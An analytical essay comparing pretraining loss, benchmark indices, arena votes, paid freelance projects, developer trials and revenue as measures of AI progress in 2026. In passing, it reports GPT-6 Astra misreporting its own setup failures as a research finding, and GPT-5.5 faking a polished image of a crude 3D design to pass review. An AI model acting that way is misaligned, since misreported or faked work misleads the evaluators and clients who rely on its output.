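The relationship between loss and capability scores changed in 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's results for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. An improvement as large as the one from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 would take about 15 months at the old rate and about two months at the new one.

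ECI has shown no comparable break this year. In a research note of 5 December, METR offered the hypothesis that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, as Techkoll reported in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). If so, two models with the same loss could get very different scores, because loss depends on one prediction at a time, whereas a reasoning model can write thousands of tokens before answering a benchmark question.

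The fall itself may have a simpler cause. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied the delayed improvements at once. The break in the data coincides with a model code-named Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as the result of two years of research. If this explanation is right, the faster fall reflects one company catching up and may not last. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. *Don't Worry About the Vase* doubts this but notes that OpenAI acknowledges using only a small amount of test text.

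### Loss, benchmarks and votes together

OpenAI's models allow a rough comparison of all three measures. The arena figures below are estimates based on ranks on the November 2026 leaderboard, which puts old and new models on one scale.

| OpenAI models | Pretraining loss | ECI | Arena rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) to GPT-5 (August 2025) | Little change | Up at least 20 points | Up about 80 points |
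| GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Fell sharply from early 2026 | Up 16 points | Up at most 75 points |

The second arena figure is only an upper limit, because GPT-6 Astra was outside the top 15 and the ninth-placed model was rated 1,502. The older GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol were each about 55 points above GPT-5. Neither ECI nor the arena rating shows a jump to match the fall in loss. Evidently, arena ratings and benchmark scores do not rise at a fixed rate as text prediction improves.

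During the first period, both measures rose a lot while loss hardly moved, but they did not rise for the same models. OpenAI trained o1 to reason, and it scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o on Anthropic's index. OpenAI also updated GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness, which had added about 85 points to its arena rating by March 2025. GPT-5, released five months later, has a much higher ECI score than GPT-4o but ranks slightly below the March version on Text Arena. Models with similar pretraining can therefore diverge on the two measures because of what their developers train them to do afterwards.

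The comparison is incomplete because OpenAI measured loss only on code and may have changed more than personality in its updates to GPT-4o. But it makes one explanation of the divergence less likely, which is that benchmark scores and arena ratings both follow the quality of pretraining, and arena ratings follow it more weakly. Arena ratings rose fastest through 2024 and most of 2025, when both measures should have been nearly flat under that explanation.

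## Tests against real work and use

Developers can tune a model for votes or for benchmarks, so a fairer test of each measure is how well it predicts a model's performance on work that someone needs done. Few studies of real work include the newest models, and most are small, but several compare models that ECI and Arena rank differently.

### Epoch AI's own tasks

In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. Hong reports that no model met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie at the top of ECI. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings.

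*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of the same tests, from October. According to Mantell and Stewart, that round had 11 tasks, including designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. The models had to find the context they needed and use tools, as a staff member would. A model's score on each task was the share of listed requirements it met.

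A task that scores 65% has still failed, because someone has to find and fix every mistake. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about the models it tested. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one independently with probability $p$. Its chance of meeting all ten is $p^{10}$, which is about 1% when $p$ is 65%, 14% when it is 82% and 60% when it is 95%. Real mistakes tend to occur together, which makes flawless work more common than this. But the calculation shows how steady gains in quality can produce almost no usable work for a long time and then a lot of it. Epoch AI has already dropped one basic chart task from the tests, because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right in one try.

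Between the two rounds, Anthropic's and OpenAI's scores moved very differently. The Arena figures below are from 22 November.

| Model | Epoch AI's tasks | Arena's Coding Index | Text Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65% (October) | 1,263 | 1,502 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 82% (November) | 1,487 | 1,502 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65% (October) | 1,279 | below 15th |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 65% (November) | 1,313 | below 15th |

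If Epoch AI kept the tasks and grading much the same, its results, like the Coding Index, show a large improvement for Fable 5.2 that Text Arena ratings do not show. The index also shows only a small gain for GPT-6.2 Astra, whose score on Epoch AI's tasks did not rise. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) offers a simple explanation for the difference between chat and work. Mowshowitz expects Fable 5.2 to be no better than the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes, and recommends Fable 5.2 for difficult, complex or long tasks.

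Text Arena does better at ordering the two companies' models. It ranks Fable 5.2 ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, as Epoch AI's graders did, while the two are equal on ECI. But Text Arena also ranks Fable 5.1 above GPT-6 Astra, and those two tied in October. Their ECI scores were close in September, when Epoch AI's Lee gave GPT-6 Astra 166 and Fable 5.1 164. Fable 5.1 ranked first on Agent Arena, but the error bars overlapped, according to the software vendor Improvado.

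Lee's breakdown also shows that two models can tie on ECI and still suit different jobs. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on the mathematics benchmarks, but on software engineering it scored 164 to Fable 5.1's 167. An average over many subjects is therefore a poor guide for an employer who needs only some of them.

A different choice of tasks reverses the November result. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, put GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 professional tasks, despite weak results in software engineering. They chose 11 fields where they expect AI to be most valuable, including chip design, law, biology and quantitative trading. Epoch AI's 11 tasks come from one research organisation, and with so few tasks, chance also affects the result. If the gap between two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average gap would have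 a standard error of 7.5 points. A 17-point gap would then probably be real, but its size would be very uncertain.

### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) covers a much wider range of work. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs built it from projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the AI's files with the professional's and decide whether a client would accept them. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

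When the index came out, the best agent automated 2.5% of projects. Less than a year later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. A reader commenting on the post by Hong and colleagues put the number of projects at 240 and GPT-5's rate at 1.7%.

| Model | Text Arena | ECI | RLI automation rate |
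|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | about 1,430 | 150 | 1.7% (4 projects) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,503 | 155.0 | 4.2% (10 projects) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1,504 | 162.5 | 15.8% (38 projects) |

Opus 4.6 scored more than 70 points higher than GPT-5 on Text Arena but completed only six more projects. Fable 5 completed 28 more projects than Opus 4.6, though their arena ratings were nearly the same. ECI rose by 5 points from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 and by 7.5 from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5, so it tracks these results better than the arena rating does.

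Part of the second step came from a better test setup. Opus 4.6 had run in an older harness, while the Center for AI Safety ran the newer models in stronger ones, with up to 24 hours per project and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved it or the budget ran out. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 both had the new setup, and Fable 5 still completed almost twice as many projects, 38 against 20. Its budget was $150 per project, compared with $50 for Opus 4.8, mainly because Fable 5 costs more per token.

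Gemini 3 Pro set the ECI record in November 2025, and its Text Arena rating is about 55 points above GPT-5's, but it completed only three projects, one fewer than GPT-5. A difference of one project means little, but it is harder to explain why Gemini 3 Pro had no lead, given its higher scores on both measures. This suggests that using professional software is a separate skill that both measures largely miss.

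The best automation rate on RLI doubled about 2.7 times in less than a year, similar to the recent pace of METR's time horizons, which double about 2.8 times a year. The similarity is partly luck, because the RLI setup improved and its rate cannot exceed 100%. The time-horizon method does not work on RLI's projects, because models did not fail more often on projects that had taken people longer. If anything, they succeeded slightly more often. Models still cannot transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. A horizon of many hours on METR's programming tasks therefore does not show which freelance jobs a model can do.

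The work was also hard to judge. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opened and inspected the files as a client might, and calibrated it on older models. The AI judge then gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9%, nearly three times the rate from human judges, and Opus 4.8 a rate of 18.8%, more than twice the human judges' rate, though it still ranked the models almost correctly. For a bathroom design, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a good-looking picture of a crude, untextured 3D model. Someone who saw only the picture would probably have approved it, and arena visitors who compare two answers on a screen are often in that position.

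Models also get low absolute scores on other tests of long professional tasks. In AA-Briefcase, a benchmark by Artificial Analysis, models work through projects with thousands of source files, such as emails, meeting transcripts and data exports. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5 met more of the requirements than any other model but met all of them on only 3% of tasks. Agents' Last Exam, from the University of California, Berkeley, has more than 1,500 tasks from 55 occupations. The news site The College Fix reports that every agent tested, including Fable 5, scored 0% on the exam's hardest tier. These results cover only one generation of models, so they cannot show how fast models are improving.

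### Timing programmers with and without AI

A randomised trial can measure whether people finish their work sooner, which no leaderboard does. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced open-source developers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one, as Willison describes. The trial covered 246 tasks. The developers thought AI had made them 20% faster, Dubach notes, but tasks took 19% longer when they were allowed to use it.

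METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported the results in February.

| | Change in time when AI was allowed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, 10 of the same developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR considers the new figures unreliable and thinks the true benefit was probably larger. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants also did not submit some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

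A trial can miss most of AI's benefit if developers hold back even a few of the tasks it speeds up most. Suppose a developer's tasks would take 100 hours without AI, and the developer submits 80 hours of them to the trial but holds back one 20-hour task. If AI saves 4% of the time on the submitted tasks and cuts the other task to two hours, the total falls to about 79 hours. The trial would record a 4% saving when the true saving is 21%.

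Time also became harder to measure. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, and some left tasks unfinished when those tasks were randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others said AI changed the quality of the result or the kind of task they attempted.

Between the trials, the productivity results went from a moderate slowdown to a moderate speed-up. Benchmarks would predict a change in that direction, but the intervals overlap, and the size of the change is too uncertain to compare with either trend. Over roughly the same period, METR's original time-horizon estimates rose almost fivefold, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5. The developers clearly did not become five times as fast on the tasks they submitted. They still had to explain each task, check the result and fix what was wrong.

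### Inside Anthropic

METR has also looked for AI's effect on a whole company's research. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025.

The estimate comes mainly from AECI, Anthropic's internal version of ECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the central figure at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

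Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the public models alone could be read as a single jump at Claude Mythos followed by the old rate of progress, but the newer internal models fit a lasting acceleration better. Arena's public leaderboard leaves out unreleased models, so it could not show this part of the trend even if voters judged perfectly.

METR measured the pace with benchmarks, so its estimate cannot show whether benchmarks exaggerate progress. The more relevant question is whether the models are useful enough to speed up research. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative guess that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of it. If the pace has doubled and 80% of the increase comes from AI, Anthropic would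 be progressing at 1.2 times the old rate without that help, so AI would be making its research about two-thirds faster.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it disclosed where they depended on redacted material. METR also said that much of that material had several plausible interpretations.

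Speeding up researchers is also much easier than replacing them. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) concludes that it cannot yet, based on early results from a test called InnovationEval. This is compatible with a speedup, because models that still need supervision can save a company a lot of time.

### What customers use and pay for

Usage partly reflects how well models serve customers' own purposes, but customers also choose by price, speed and habit. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and Kan and colleagues point out that many tasks are not worth that price. The best model can therefore get little use if a cheaper one is good enough.

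Usage data are also incomplete. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Tsyvinski, 2026) uses records from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to more than 400 models. The records cover about two quadrillion tokens, only 2% of global use.

Tsyvinski's results suggest that agents and chat have different economic effects. The study measured each public US company's exposure to AI agents by how closely its share price moved with weekly agent use, then compared this with 34.8 million job postings. Companies one standard deviation more exposed to agents had 2.1% lower growth in postings over the next six months and 3.2% lower over nine. The difference was concentrated in non-senior jobs. Exposure to AI use in general had no significant relation to postings once the analysis accounted for exposure to agents. This is consistent with agents improving in ways that chat votes don't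 measure, but share prices reflect investors' expectations, and the companies most exposed to agents may have been cutting back for other reasons.

Revenue appears to follow the steeper trend. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. But the total can accelerate without any company speeding up, because faster-growing companies become a larger part of it. Todd estimates that OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. If Anthropic had a tenth of the total and OpenAI the rest, growing 3.5-fold, the total would grow about 4.2-fold. If each had half, it would grow about 6.8-fold.

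### Is the gap between checkable and open-ended work growing?

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. If they are right about the chasm, ECI and time horizons increasingly overstate what models can do in most jobs.

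There is good evidence for a gap. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needs judgement. They gave Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch AI's style and asked for a graphic, but its chart was cluttered, while a human designer's was clean. In the best RLI result, 84% of projects fell below a professional's standard.

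The claim that the gap is growing has much weaker support, and RLI is the strongest evidence against it. Most of RLI's projects have no answer key, and many depend on taste, yet the best automation rate rose more than sixfold in less than a year. The improvement from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's tasks is also evidence against the claim. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) describes a video with a twist ending that Fable 5.2 made in one attempt when asked for something that would impress Mollick's readers. Mollick judged the video to be at the level of a human expert. Mollick still finds areas where the model falls well behind people, but says the weaknesses are no longer simple errors. The video is much weaker evidence than RLI's 240 graded projects because it is a single example chosen for publication.

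Whether a gap is growing can also depend on how one measures it. On RLI, success on open-ended projects rose from 2.5% to 15.8%. If success on verifiable tasks had risen from 60% to 80% over the same period, the gap would have widened from about 58 percentage points to 64. But the odds of success would have risen 2.7-fold on the verifiable tasks, compared with 7.3-fold on the open-ended projects, so by that measure the gap would have narrowed.

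Anthropic's score on Epoch AI's tasks rose by 17 points within a few weeks, while OpenAI's did not rise. This difference also makes the idea of a single, general gap less convincing. Progress on open-ended work seems to depend heavily on what each developer does, as progress on benchmarks and in chat votes did before.
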